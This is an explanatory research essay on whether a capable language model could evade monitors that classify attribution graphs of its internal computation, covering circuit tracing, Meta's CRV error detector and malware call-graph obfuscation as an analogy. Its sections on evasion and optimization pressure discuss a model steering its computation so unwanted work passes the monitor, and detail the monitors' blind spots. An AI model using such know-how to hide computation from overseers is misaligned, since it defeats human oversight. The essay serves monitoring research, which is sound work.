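# Could a capable model evade monitors that read the structure of its internal computation?

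## What a structural monitor is and what evading one would mean

A structural monitor is software that represents part of a language model's internal computation as a graph, a set of points connected by lines, while the model works on a prompt. A classifier then labels the computation normal or abnormal based on the graph's shape. A capable model would evade the monitor if it carried out a computation its developers do not want while the graph of that computation looked harmless. Structural monitors for AI are too new to have a long record under attack, but malware detectors have one because analysts have sorted programs by graphs of their code for more than fifteen years.

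Until now developers have had something easier to read than a graph, which is the chain of thought, the reasoning that the strongest models write out before they answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, presents it in its *Issue Brief* (2026) as a partial way out of the "black box" problem, in which people can see a model's answer but often can't understand how the model reached it. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that reading the chain of thought can be far more effective than watching actions and outputs alone. But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), endorsed by experts including Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever, warned that it might be fragile, so its usefulness may not last.

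A model's written reasoning can become less useful for monitoring in two ways. First, the model may get better at working things out without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems with no written working. The problems would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about 6 minutes for those earlier models had managed. Second, the model may get better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reported that this ability was still low across leading models in March 2026. By November, the company had found that reinforcement learning (training by reward) and training on text from other models can raise it. OpenAI's *What affects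 chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) calls both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability, but concludes from them that models will become harder to monitor through their written reasoning as they scale. AISI's testing points the same way. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

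This is why researchers are interested in reading the computation itself. In a summary of AISI's *Loss of Oversight* report of May 2026, Taylor and his co-authors call methods that look inside the model a promising backstop, but say they are not yet mature enough to make up for losses of oversight elsewhere.

### Text, activations and graphs

A language model is a neural network that splits its input into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention moves information between tokens, and then a block called an MLP transforms each token's list separately. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every possible next token. The numbers that pass through the layers on a given prompt are called activations. They are different from the model's weights,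 which are set in training and stay the same from one prompt to the next.

A token's activations at one layer can be a list of thousands of numbers, and a single number seldom means anything a person could name. Researchers therefore train a second, smaller system to convert this list of *d* numbers, most of them nonzero, into a much longer list of *D* numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each position in the longer list is a feature, and some features correspond to recognisable things. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues, 2025) found that the activity of one feature in the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, was associated with multiplication.

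Monitors differ in which of these things they take as input. A text monitor, often a second language model, reads the monitored model's answers, actions and chain of thought. An activation probe is a small classifier that reads the model's activations. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* points out that probes add almost no computation, because the model has to compute its activations anyway. Probes form the bottom layer of the system in OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026). A structural monitor reads an attribution graph, which shows which features influenced which others, and which influenced the output, on one prompt.

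The main example of a structural monitor is the one that Zhao and colleagues built at Meta, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV). It checks the individual steps of Llama's written solutions to logic and arithmetic problems. For step *i*, CRV builds an attribution graph *G<sub>i</sub>* and computes from it a fixed list of numbers, the graph fingerprint:

x<sub>i</sub> = φ(G<sub>i</sub>)

Among these numbers are the count of active features, the graph's density (the share of possible connections that exist) and measures of centrality (how far a point serves as a hub). A trained classifier *f* then turns the fingerprint into a verdict, *correct* or *incorrect*:

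ŷ<sub>i</sub> = f(x<sub>i</sub>)

CRV is designed to detect mistakes. Its success with arithmetic errors is only indirect evidence that deception or sabotage would also show in the shape of a graph.

The field has no settled vocabulary. Zhao and colleagues call text-level methods "black-box", probes "gray-box" and their own method "white-box", while Taylor uses "white-box" for any method that reads the model's internals, including probes. This difference matters for reports that white-box monitoring is already in use, which usually refer to probes.

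A probe takes less work than a graph, but researchers at Meta argue that it can only detect an internal state that tends to accompany errors, not explain how the computation went wrong. They suggest that a graph might explain this, much as a record of a program's execution helps a programmer find a bug. People have long been classifying graphs of software, too.

### The shape of a program

A program that prints the average of some temperature readings might have four functions, which are named pieces of code that can call, or run, one another. *Main* first calls *load* to read the data from a file, then calls *report* to print the result. *Report* calls *mean* to calculate the average.

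The call graph of this program has a point for each function and an arrow for each call, so it has four points and three arrows. Four points can have at most twelve arrows between them (not counting functions that call themselves), so the density is 3/12, or 0.25.

A control-flow graph shows what happens inside a function. Its points are blocks of instructions that always run straight through, and its arrows are the possible moves from block to block. *Mean* has four blocks. The first sets a running total to zero. The second checks whether any readings are left. If there are, the third adds the next reading and jumps back to the check; if not, the fourth divides the total by the number of readings and returns the result. The graph therefore has four points and four arrows, and two of the arrows form a loop. Bilot, El Madhoun and colleagues (2023) note in *A Survey on Malware Detection with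 Graph Representation Learning* that call graphs give an overview of the whole program, which control-flow graphs lack, but generally lose the detail inside functions, so some detectors combine the two.

Now suppose someone renames the four functions, reorders them in the file and swaps a few instructions for equivalent ones. Many of the file's bytes change, but the call graph still has four points and three arrows, connected as before.

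Malware analysts wanted this stability. Traditional antivirus software checks files for signatures, which are patterns taken from known malware. Malware authors learned to defeat it by obfuscation, which means rewriting or encrypting code so that it looks different but does the same thing. *Malware Classification based on Call Graph Clustering* (2010) proposes comparing programs at a more abstract level, by sorting malware into families according to the similarity of their call graphs. *Applications of Graph Integration to Function Comparison and Malware Classification* (2018) reviews work that used the similarity of control-flow graphs to recognise malware that mutates its own code. It goes further and describes classification by control-flow features as "robust to adversarial examples", which are inputs altered to mislead the classifier.

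The toy program gives some reason to doubt this. *Bayesian Deep Learning for Graphs* (2022) distinguishes obfuscation that stays within a function from obfuscation that adds calls between functions. A detector that reads only the bare call graph is immune to changes within functions, but added calls change what it reads. A malware author can add calls, though this is harder to do safely because some of the mechanisms depend on information that exists only while the program runs. If the temperature program had a fifth function that did nothing, and *main* called it, the printed average would be the same, but the call graph would have five points and four arrows, and its density would fall from 0.25 to 0.20. So the usual disguises change a program's call graph less than its bytes, but many different call graphs can still produce the same behaviour.

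### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Here, a classifier takes a graph's fingerprint and returns a score, say 0.8. The score is higher the more the graph resembles the unwanted examples in the classifier's training data. The operator picks a threshold, say 0.7, and the monitor flags every graph that scores above it. Lowering the threshold catches more unwanted cases but also raises more false alarms.

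The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that the classifier flags. It means little without the threshold used. Zhao and colleagues set theirs so that CRV caught 95% of the incorrect arithmetic steps, and it also flagged 37.09% of the correct ones. The best competing method flagged 63.33%.

Researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to compare classifiers without choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unwanted item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect ranking gives 100%. CRV reached 92.47% on arithmetic, compared with 76.45% for the strongest alternative.

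Those figures describe how a classifier performs on items that nobody has tampered with. The attack success rate is the share of correctly flagged items that an attacker can alter so that they pass. *PhantomCall* (2026), an attack that changes the call graphs of Windows malware, had a success rate of 85% to 100% across three classifiers of different design.

A monitor can have a high AUROC even if attacks on it often succeed. AUROC is an average over unaltered items, but an attacker only needs to find an altered version of each item that scores low.

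### What counts as evasion

Evasion of a structural monitor means that the unwanted computation still happens, but the monitor judges its graph benign, and that this comes about because some process favoured computations whose graphs pass. With *t* for the threshold, and *c* and *c′* for two computations that do the same unwanted thing, the situation is

f(φ(G(c))) > t and f(φ(G(c′))) ≤ t,

where *f* now stands for the classifier's score, and something has pushed the model from *c* towards *c′*.

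A model evades a monitor only if the unwanted computation still happens. If a developer retrains a model and the alarms stop, the model may have given up the unwanted computation, in which case there is nothing to detect. It may also be doing the same thing as before by a route that the monitor does not detect. The monitor's output is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes evidence from outside the monitor. For malware, that evidence is fairly easy to get, because an analyst can run the altered program and see whether it still does its damage.

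Evasion, as defined above, differs from ordinary error because it involves a process that favours passing the monitor. At the threshold above, CRV misses 5% of incorrect arithmetic steps. That rate should stay near 5% as long as the steps keep coming from the same source, but it is no longer a guide once a process selects for steps that pass. Suppose an unwanted computation could be carried out in twenty ways, each with an independent 5% chance of passing. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>, or about 64%, and a process that kept whichever one passed would soon produce little else. Real variants are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration, but a miss rate measured without selection does not set an upper limit on the rate under selection.

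The general name for such selection is optimization pressure, meaning any process that repeatedly favours whatever scores better. It requires no intention on anyone's part. In an AI model it could come from three places:

- Training could supply it, if the rewards, or a developer's choice among several trained versions, favoured models that set off the monitor less often.
- An outsider could supply it by trying one prompt after another and keeping those that get the unwanted behaviour without an alarm.
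- The model could supply it by its own choice, if it knew or guessed how the monitor worked and could steer its internal computation to suit.

To judge how likely evasion is, we need to know how the monitor turns a computation into a graph and the graph into a verdict. We also need to know what happened to the same parts in malware detectors when people attacked them, hardened them and tried to prove them safe. Then we need to ask how strong each source of pressure is in an AI model, and whether neural networks are similar enough to programs for the malware record to count as evidence about them.

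## How a graph of a language model's computation is made, and what it omits

Circuit tracing is the main method for making attribution graphs. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) applied it to two Anthropic models, an 18-layer research model and the commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. In outline, researchers train a simpler stand-in for part of the model, fit it to the model's run on one prompt, and record how much each feature contributed to later features and to the output. Every stage omits information that a monitor cannot recover from the finished graph alone.

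### A stand-in for the MLP blocks

Circuit tracing uses the features of a transcoder as the points of its graph, rather than the model's own neurons, the individual units inside its MLP blocks. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes a graph of them hard to read. A transcoder receives the same input as an MLP block and learns to produce the same output, but with only a few features active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) contrasts transcoders with sparse autoencoders, which learn to reproduce a set of activations from themselves. Transcoder features suit a graph of computation because they describe what a layer does to its input, while an autoencoder's features describe what the layer contains.

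Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, whose features can contribute to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later layer. Let *u<sub>ℓ</sub>* be the list of numbers that enters the MLP in layer *ℓ* for one token, and *m<sub>ℓ</sub>* the list that comes out. The transcoder first computes how active each of the layer's features is:

a<sub>ℓ</sub> = JumpReLU(E<sub>ℓ</sub> u<sub>ℓ</sub>)

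Here *E<sub>ℓ</sub>* is a table of trained weights, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged. The transcoder then reconstructs the MLP's output from the active features of this layer and all earlier ones:

m̂<sub>ℓ</sub> = D<sub>1→ℓ</sub> a<sub>1</sub> + D<sub>2→ℓ</sub> a<sub>2</sub> + … + D<sub>ℓ→ℓ</sub> a<sub>ℓ</sub>

The table *D<sub>k→ℓ</sub>* holds the weights that the features of layer *k* use to write to layer *ℓ*. Training reduces the squared difference between *m̂<sub>ℓ</sub>* and *m<sub>ℓ</sub>*, summed over all layers, plus a penalty on active features. The penalty keeps the number of active features small and the features readable, but it makes the reconstruction less accurate. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, an average of 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest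 for Haiku had 30 million features, an average of 235 active per token, and an error of 21.7%.

### From replacement model to graph

Researchers can build a replacement model that runs on any prompt by swapping the transcoder in for all the MLP blocks and keeping the original attention layers. With the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues kept only prompts on which the original model was right but less than 80% confident, so the figure doesn't measure the match rate on ordinary text, much of which is easy to predict. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that the figure also doesn't come from a large model. The mismatches arise partly because errors build up, since an error in one layer alters the input to the next and the transcoder wasn't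 trained on such altered inputs.

Researchers want to explain the original model, so they correct the replacement for each prompt, which produces a local replacement model. They run the original on the prompt, record the difference between the real MLP output and the reconstruction for every layer and token, and add this difference back as a constant. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalization denominators at their values from the original run. Attention patterns set how much information each token's position takes from each earlier position. The model divides its activations by the normalization denominators to keep them in a steady range. With these changes, the local replacement model gives exactly the same output as the original. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) notes that this holds only for the given input, because the corrections are specific to it.

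Freezing also simplifies the arithmetic. With attention and normalization constant, all that happens between one feature and the next is addition and multiplication by fixed numbers, so the input to each feature is a plain sum of contributions from earlier points. The contribution of a source *p* to a target *q* is the weight of the edge between them:

A<sub>p→q</sub> = a<sub>p</sub> w<sub>p→q</sub>

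In this formula, *a<sub>p</sub>* is the source's activation, and *w<sub>p→q</sub>* is the source's linear effect on the target, meaning how much the target's input would rise if the source's activation rose by one.

A simple graph might have three points: a feature P, a feature Q, and the model's score for one possible next token. P has an activation of 2.0. Its linear effect is 0.4 on Q and 0.3 on the output, so its two edges weigh 2.0 × 0.4 = 0.8 and 2.0 × 0.3 = 0.6. Q receives 0.8. If that is above Q's threshold, Q's activation is also 0.8. Q's linear effect on the output is 1.5, so its edge weighs 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2. The output's score is 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8. A third of that came directly from P and two thirds came through Q.

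A real graph also has points for the prompt's tokens, and it can have millions of edges even when the prompt is short, so researchers prune it. They rank the points by their direct and indirect influence on the output and keep the highest-ranked ones until these account for about 80% of the total influence. They then prune the edges in a similar way. At the default settings, Ameisen and colleagues cut the number of points about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold, and the pruned graph explains 20% less of the model's behaviour.

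The researchers chose the pruning settings by hand to keep the graphs a manageable size, and they call the choice arbitrary. It hardly matters to a person reading the graph, but it does matter to a structural monitor, because the number of points and the density are part of the fingerprint. For the same acronym prompt, four pruning settings gave graphs of 236, 137, 55 and 27 points. A monitor's figures are therefore meaningful only for one fixed setting.

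### Points with no inputs

In the example above, the transcoder captured everything. Suppose instead that in the original model Q's activation is 1.0 and the output's score is 2.5. The corrections then have to supply the 0.2 that Q lacks. Q's edge to the output now has a weight of 1.5, and the corrections add another 0.4 directly to the output, bringing its score to 0.6 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 2.5. The graph represents these corrections as error nodes, which have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so it doesn't show the earlier computation that produced the 0.2 and the 0.4.

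Researchers use two scores to measure how far a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's direct input that comes from anything other than error nodes, with more weight given to influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of all influence on the output that starts from the prompt rather than from error nodes. The replacement score is usually lower because it follows whole chains of influence, and a longer chain has more places where an error can enter. In the example, the output gets 84% of its direct input from features, and Q gets 80%. But only 72% of the influence on the output can be traced back to P: 24% directly and 48% through Q (80% of the 60% that Q contributes). The other 28% starts at error nodes.

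On a representative prompt, the cross-layer transcoder for the 18-layer model scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Per-layer transcoders, whose features write only to their own layer, scored 0.78 and 0.37. The graphs for some prompts are much worse. When Ameisen and colleagues traced Haiku's refusal of one oddly formatted request, they could not find where the refusal came from, and almost all the nodes on the request's tokens were error nodes.

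The interpretable part of a graph can depend on error nodes, which researchers can't interpret, so it would be wrong to treat these nodes as noise that a better graph could drop. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a related kind of feature graph in which removing certain error nodes severely disrupted the model.

The default graph also leaves out inactive features, though a feature's inactivity sometimes matters. For example, Haiku has "can't answer" features that promote declining to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. To explain why the model answered a question about someone, one would need to know what suppressed the "can't answer" features, which the graph omits because they are inactive.

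### Why attention moved the information

Because researchers freeze the attention patterns, the original graphs show what information moved from one token to another but not why. Ameisen and colleagues gave Haiku a sentence about visiting "Aunt Sally", followed by a second sentence that broke off after "Aunt", and the model continued with "Sally". The graph had a strong edge from the first "Sally" to the output but didn't show why the model had attended to that word. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" to the letter B in the prompt but omitted the key step, how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The researchers found many cases in which this gap made their graphs "essentially useless".

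Four months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) filled in much of what was missing. An attention layer consists of many heads, each with its own attention pattern. A head computes a score for each pair of positions by multiplying a list of numbers from the position that receives information by a list from the position that supplies it. Each list is roughly a sum of features, so the score can be divided among pairs of features, one from each side. If three features are active on one side and four on the other, the score is divided among twelve pairs. The researchers also calculated how much each head contributed to each edge in the graph.

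In the "Aunt Sally" case, some attention heads responded to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Scaling down the features for names of aunts and uncles at the word "Sally" within these heads made the model stop repeating "Sally" and predict generic names for aunts. In the multiple-choice case, the heads responded to a "correct answer" feature on the right option. How the model had computed that feature remained unclear, because error nodes prevented tracing it further back.

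In this extension, the number of possible routes through attention heads grows exponentially with the number of layers between two features. To avoid this, Kamath and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features at every layer, so that each edge spans just one layer. But the steps through the MLP blocks are then no longer linear, and the edge weights may be valid only very close to the prompt being studied. The method also explains a head's scores but not its final pattern, in which positions compete for attention. To learn why a head attended to one position, researchers may have to work out why it attended less to others, which they still do by hand.

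Tracing attention can be slow, too. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) reports that a graph of this type took several hours to compute for the small model GPT-2. Cutting this to several minutes required first training the model further to use fewer attention connections. Using this method for monitoring would therefore require changing the monitored model.

### The same output by a different mechanism

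A graph with no error nodes and a full account of attention could still be wrong, because a transcoder might produce the right MLP output by a different mechanism from the MLP's. Mechanistic faithfulness is the extent to which a replacement component uses the same mechanism as the original. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note, compares the problem to sorting algorithms, many of which return the same sorted list by different steps. The exact match between the outputs of the local replacement model and the original model is no evidence of faithfulness, because the corrections force the outputs to agree however badly the transcoder works.

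Olah demonstrated the problem with a tiny network that turned each number in a list into its absolute value. He repeated one list in the transcoder's training data. Even when that list made up only 5% of the data, the transcoder developed a feature that detected the list and output all its absolute values at once. The network itself processed that list like any other.

*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* describes a different failure, in a small network that computes a logical formula in several steps. The cross-layer transcoder can replace those steps with a sum of one-step computations that lead straight from input to output. Its output is still correct, but the graph omits the intermediate results. The penalty on active features encourages this, because one early feature that writes to many layers incurs a smaller penalty than a chain of features.

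Something similar may happen in real models. On a prompt about capital cities, per-layer transcoders gave a seven-step chain of features for Copenhagen, while the cross-layer transcoder collapsed them all into features in the first layer. Ameisen and colleagues value this shortening because it makes graphs easier to read, but acknowledge that it can hide real steps. Paths from prompt to output averaged 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with per-layer ones. So the graph's shape, which a structural monitor classifies, depends partly on which kind of transcoder researchers choose.

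To test whether a graph is faithful to the model, researchers change a feature inside the original model and check whether later features and the output change as the graph predicts. Haiku's graph for 36 + 59 had one path for the last digit of the sum and others for its approximate size. When the researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98 instead of 95. It got the last digit wrong but the approximate size right, as the graph had suggested.

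Ameisen and colleagues also ran broader tests on the 18-layer model. On 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph in turn and compared the effects on later features with the influence that the graph assigned. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement. They then made the same change in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction. Over further layers, the effects in the two models differed more, especially in size. Larger transcoders, which reconstruct the MLP outputs better, did slightly worse on this test.

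A direct edge between two features is almost certain to pass such a test, because the test largely repeats the arithmetic that produced the edge. Only indirect effects, which pass through other features, can seriously test the graph. The researchers also froze attention patterns during the tests. The good results over short distances are therefore weaker evidence for the graph than they appear, and it is harder to dismiss the poor results over long distances.

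### Measurements on larger models

Researchers have since applied the method to larger open models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which presents a software library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness scores of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B. Training the Llama transcoder took 17 hours on eight H100 processors. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.617 for replacement and 0.902 for completeness on Qwen3-8B-Base, which has roughly eight times as many parameters as the Llama model. Its 100 test prompts excluded easy predictions, so model size alone may not explain the lower scores.

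The Qwen transcoder left 27% of the variance in the MLP outputs unexplained. When Zhuo and colleagues allowed every layer the same number of active features, the unexplained share rose above 40% in layers 15 to 19 of 36, and these middle layers were the hardest to reconstruct. Ameisen and colleagues found many of the more abstract features in middle layers.

Each doubling of the number of features cut the unexplained share by only about 11%. If that trend continued, halving the share would take about 76 times as many features. Zhuo and colleagues say that the computing required kept them from going larger. At the fastest speed they report, a full training run would take about a day and a half on 128 processors.

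A stand-in for less of the model can match it more closely. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* (2026) used transcoders to represent only what further training had changed in a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model. The stand-in's top choice of next token matched the reasoning model's 86% to 91% of the time. But the model from before that training already matched on about 61% of tokens without transcoders, and features of this kind don't explain anything the two models share.

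None of these scores measures faithfulness. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) tested it more directly by comparing how a transcoder and the real MLP respond to tiny changes in their input. For Google's Gemma 3 4B, the similarity was about 0.3 out of 1. Olah argues that some of an MLP's response is a by-product of packing many features into few neurons, and that a good transcoder shouldn't copy it, so a perfect 1 may not be the right target. But nearly all the similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons. The remaining features alone reached only about 0.05.

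They also trained pairs of transcoders that differed only in their random starting weights. When each had a million features, only about 22,000 features in one closely matched a feature in the other, so a network may not have a single correct graph. These results are for per-layer transcoders. For cross-layer transcoders, they have only preliminary evidence from two small models, but it suggests that the links across layers are also unfaithful.

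A transcoder can also go out of date when its model changes. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers changed a single fact stored in a model and kept using the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the median replacement score fell by about 0.3, but completeness fell by only about 0.06, because error nodes accounted for what the transcoder no longer captured. Training the transcoder further on the edited model did not restore the replacement score. Developers often update their models, and a developer who tracked only completeness could easily miss such a change.

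Circuit tracing began at Anthropic, where the interpretability team used to focus on fully understanding networks by breaking them down into interpretable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team has shifted towards safety work that can produce benefits immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The monitoring techniques it now wants to improve inspect activations directly.

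An incomplete graph can still be useful to a classifier, as CRV's results on arithmetic show. But a verdict of "benign" applies only to the part of the computation that the graph captures. In the Qwen graphs, about 38% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes, even before pruning. A classifier can count those nodes and add up their weights, but the graph contains no information about what produced them. The size of the captured part varies from prompt to prompt, so an operator would need the replacement score for each prompt alongside the verdict.

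## How the graph becomes a verdict, and how accurate the verdicts are

An attribution graph can have thirty points or several hundred, but most classifiers need input of a fixed size. CRV, Meta's monitor for reasoning errors in Llama 3.1 8B, therefore reduces every graph to a fixed-size summary. Some other detectors pass the graph itself to a neural network designed for graphs. Both approaches do better than chance at finding errors or hallucinations, and some evidence suggests that graphs can also reveal jailbreaks. None of these detectors is aimed at deliberate deception. An operator who wanted CRV to catch nearly every error would also have to accept far more false alarms than correct detections.

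### From graph to score

Zhao and colleagues trained one transcoder for each of Llama's MLP blocks, with 131,072 features each, of which 128 are active at a time. For every reasoning step they trace a graph back from the step's last token and prune it. They then compute three families of numbers:

- Global statistics include the number of active features, the number of points left after pruning, and two measures of how certain Llama is about its next token.
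- Node statistics describe how strongly the features fire, how much the features and the error nodes influence the output, and how many active features each layer has.
- Topological statistics describe the connections. They include density, centrality, the number of disconnected pieces, and the length of the shortest path from the prompt to the output.

Only the topological family describes shape in the strict sense. Llama's certainty about its next token can be computed from the output probabilities, without looking inside the model.

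The classifier is a gradient boosting model, which adds up the outputs of many small decision trees. A decision tree asks a few yes-or-no questions about the fingerprint, such as whether the density is above some value, and returns a number that depends on the answers. Training adds the trees one at a time, and each new tree corrects some of the error that the earlier ones have left. With *h<sub>m</sub>* for the output of tree *m*, the total for a fingerprint *x* is

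F(x) = F<sub>0</sub> + η (h<sub>1</sub>(x) + h<sub>2</sub>(x) + … + h<sub>M</sub>(x)),

where *F<sub>0</sub>* is a starting value and *η* is a small constant that limits the effect of any one tree. The total serves as the step's score.

### Accuracy on three tasks

The researchers tested CRV on arithmetic expressions, on Boolean expressions (combinations of true and false with *and*, *or* and *not*), and on GSM8K, a benchmark of school-level word problems. They labelled each step of Llama's solutions as correct or incorrect. For arithmetic and Boolean problems, they kept a step only if a larger Llama model and an automatic check agreed on its label. For GSM8K, they relied on the larger model alone. They discarded everything after the first wrong step in a solution, because it is unclear whether a later step counts as correct if its calculation is valid but uses a wrong number.

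| Task | Labelled steps | Share wrong | CRV's AUROC | Best alternative's AUROC | CRV's false positive rate at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 155,434 | 1.2% | 92.5% | 76.5% | 37.1% |
| Boolean | 126,624 | 0.2% | 75.9% | 58.8% | 79.2% |
| GSM8K | 8,737 | 6.6% | 70.2% | 62.6% | 79.6% |

CRV beat every alternative on every task, but its best result came on the most artificial kind of problem, for which it had plenty of training data. Its AUROC was lowest on GSM8K, the only task in ordinary language. The Boolean figures are also uncertain, because the test set could have contained only about 50 wrong steps.

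The comparison favours CRV in one respect, because CRV had learned from labelled steps of the same task, while the best alternative on each task was an untrained formula applied to Llama's output scores. The trained alternatives, which were activation probes, did little better than guessing, with AUROCs between 53% and 56%. On two of the three tasks, a simple probe worked best on the token embeddings, which the model has not yet processed. Probes have done better elsewhere. *Neural Message-Passing on Attention Graphs for Hallucination Detection* (Frasca, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2025) reports 78% for a probe that judged whether another small model, Mistral 7B, had answered mathematics questions correctly. That task is different, so the result doesn't show that the Meta probes were badly made, but it is a reason not to conclude from CRV's results that graphs generally beat probes by a wide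 margin.

Part of the signal CRV uses to detect an error is present before Llama writes the step containing it. When Zhao and colleagues traced the graph from the end of the previous step instead, AUROC fell only to 86% on arithmetic and hardly changed on GSM8K.

### False alarms when errors are rare

Suppose CRV checks 10,000 arithmetic steps and 100 of them are wrong, which is close to the actual error rate. At the threshold that catches 95% of errors, it flags 95 of the wrong steps and about 3,670 (37.1%) of the 9,900 correct ones. A person checking the flags would have to go through about 40 for each real error.

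The share of flags that are real is called precision. If *p* is the share of steps that are wrong, *r* the detection rate and *q* the false positive rate, then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)q).

Precision in the arithmetic example is 0.0095 / (0.0095 + 0.3673), or about 2.5%. For half the flags to be real errors at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall below 1%. Precision gets worse as the thing being detected gets rarer. If one step in 10,000 were wrong, CRV would raise about 3,900 false alarms for every error it caught. Sabotage by a deployed model would presumably be rarer than arithmetic errors, so the rarer case is more relevant.

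An operator could set a higher threshold and accept more misses. CRV's precision on arithmetic, averaged over all detection rates, was 28.9%, compared with 5.6% for the best alternative and about 1.2% for flagging at random. The steps with the highest scores are therefore wrong much more often than 2.5% of the time. On Boolean problems, CRV's average precision was below 1%.

Even a method with a false positive rate of 37% would be useful as a first filter that passed suspicious steps on to a better check, since it would remove more than 60% of the work. But a first filter has to use little computation, and Zhao and colleagues say CRV takes orders of magnitude more than text-level methods and probes. They present it as a scientific instrument rather than a method for routine use.

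### What the classifier responds to

To find out which statistics mattered most, the researchers removed one family at a time and retrained the classifier on arithmetic. Removing the node statistics had the largest effect, lowering AUROC from 92.5% to 88.3% and raising the false positive rate from 37% to 49%. Removing the global statistics had a somewhat smaller effect. Removing the topological statistics had the smallest, lowering AUROC to 90.9% and raising the false positive rate to 39%.

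So CRV would work nearly as well without the part of its fingerprint that describes how the graph is connected. Its accuracy is therefore only weak evidence that the shape of a computation reveals errors. Much of the signal seems to lie in how strongly particular features fire. The connections may still contain more information than this result suggests, because the families overlap. For example, the number of points in a graph is a global statistic, but it also affects density.

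The choice of classifier made a fairly small difference. Logistic regression, which takes a weighted sum of the fingerprint's numbers, had a slightly higher AUROC than gradient boosting on Boolean problems and GSM8K, but its AUROC was three points lower on arithmetic.

When Zhao and colleagues compressed the fingerprints to two dimensions and plotted them, the wrong steps formed a dense cluster inside the wider cloud of correct ones. Some correct steps lay well away from the wrong ones, but no region contained only wrong steps. The researchers interpret many errors as near misses, in which the computation goes almost as it should. A two-dimensional plot leaves out much of what the classifier can use, but the overlap is consistent with the high false positive rates. It also means that a wrong computation need not look unusual, since many correct ones look just like it.

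The structural signs of an error also differ from task to task. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored only 57% on GSM8K, and one trained on GSM8K scored 46% on Boolean problems, which is worse than guessing. A classifier trained on all three tasks roughly matched the single-task classifiers on arithmetic and GSM8K but scored ten points lower on Boolean problems. So one classifier can learn several kinds of error if it is trained on labelled examples of each. A program can label arithmetic errors by checking the answers, but labelled examples of sabotage by a capable model would be much harder to get, since developers have few confirmed cases.

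Two interventions provide some evidence that the fingerprints reflect causes of error and not just side effects. Given 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), Llama correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied too early and wrote 7 × 14 = 98. CRV flagged the step, and the researchers traced the flag to the last-layer multiplication feature, which was unusually active. When they switched this feature off, Llama got the correct answer, 147. In another case they fixed an error by strengthening a feature. Both examples were hand-picked, and each involved changing the activity of a single feature, so they support the node statistics more than the topological ones.

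### Detectors of wrong answers and hallucinations

Other researchers have dropped the handmade fingerprint, or supplemented it, with a graph neural network. Such a network keeps a list of numbers for each point in the graph and updates it over several rounds using the lists of neighbouring points, a process called message passing. In simplified form, the update for point *i* is

h<sub>i</sub><sup>new</sup> = U(h<sub>i</sub>, Σ<sub>j</sub> M(h<sub>i</sub>, h<sub>j</sub>, e<sub>ij</sub>)),

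where the sum runs over the neighbours *j*, *e<sub>ij</sub>* describes the connection between the two points, and *U* and *M* are small trained networks. After the last round, the network pools all the points' lists into one, for instance by averaging them, and computes the verdict from that.

In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) used a network of this kind to detect wrong answers in retrieval-augmented generation, where software looks up documents and adds them to the model's prompt. They traced Llama 3 8B's answers to questions that required combining several passages, and merged the features at each token so that the graph showed influence between tokens. Graphs of correct answers had longer paths, more connections and influence spread more evenly over their points, while a few points dominated the graphs of wrong answers. The same differences appeared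 in Qwen3 8B.

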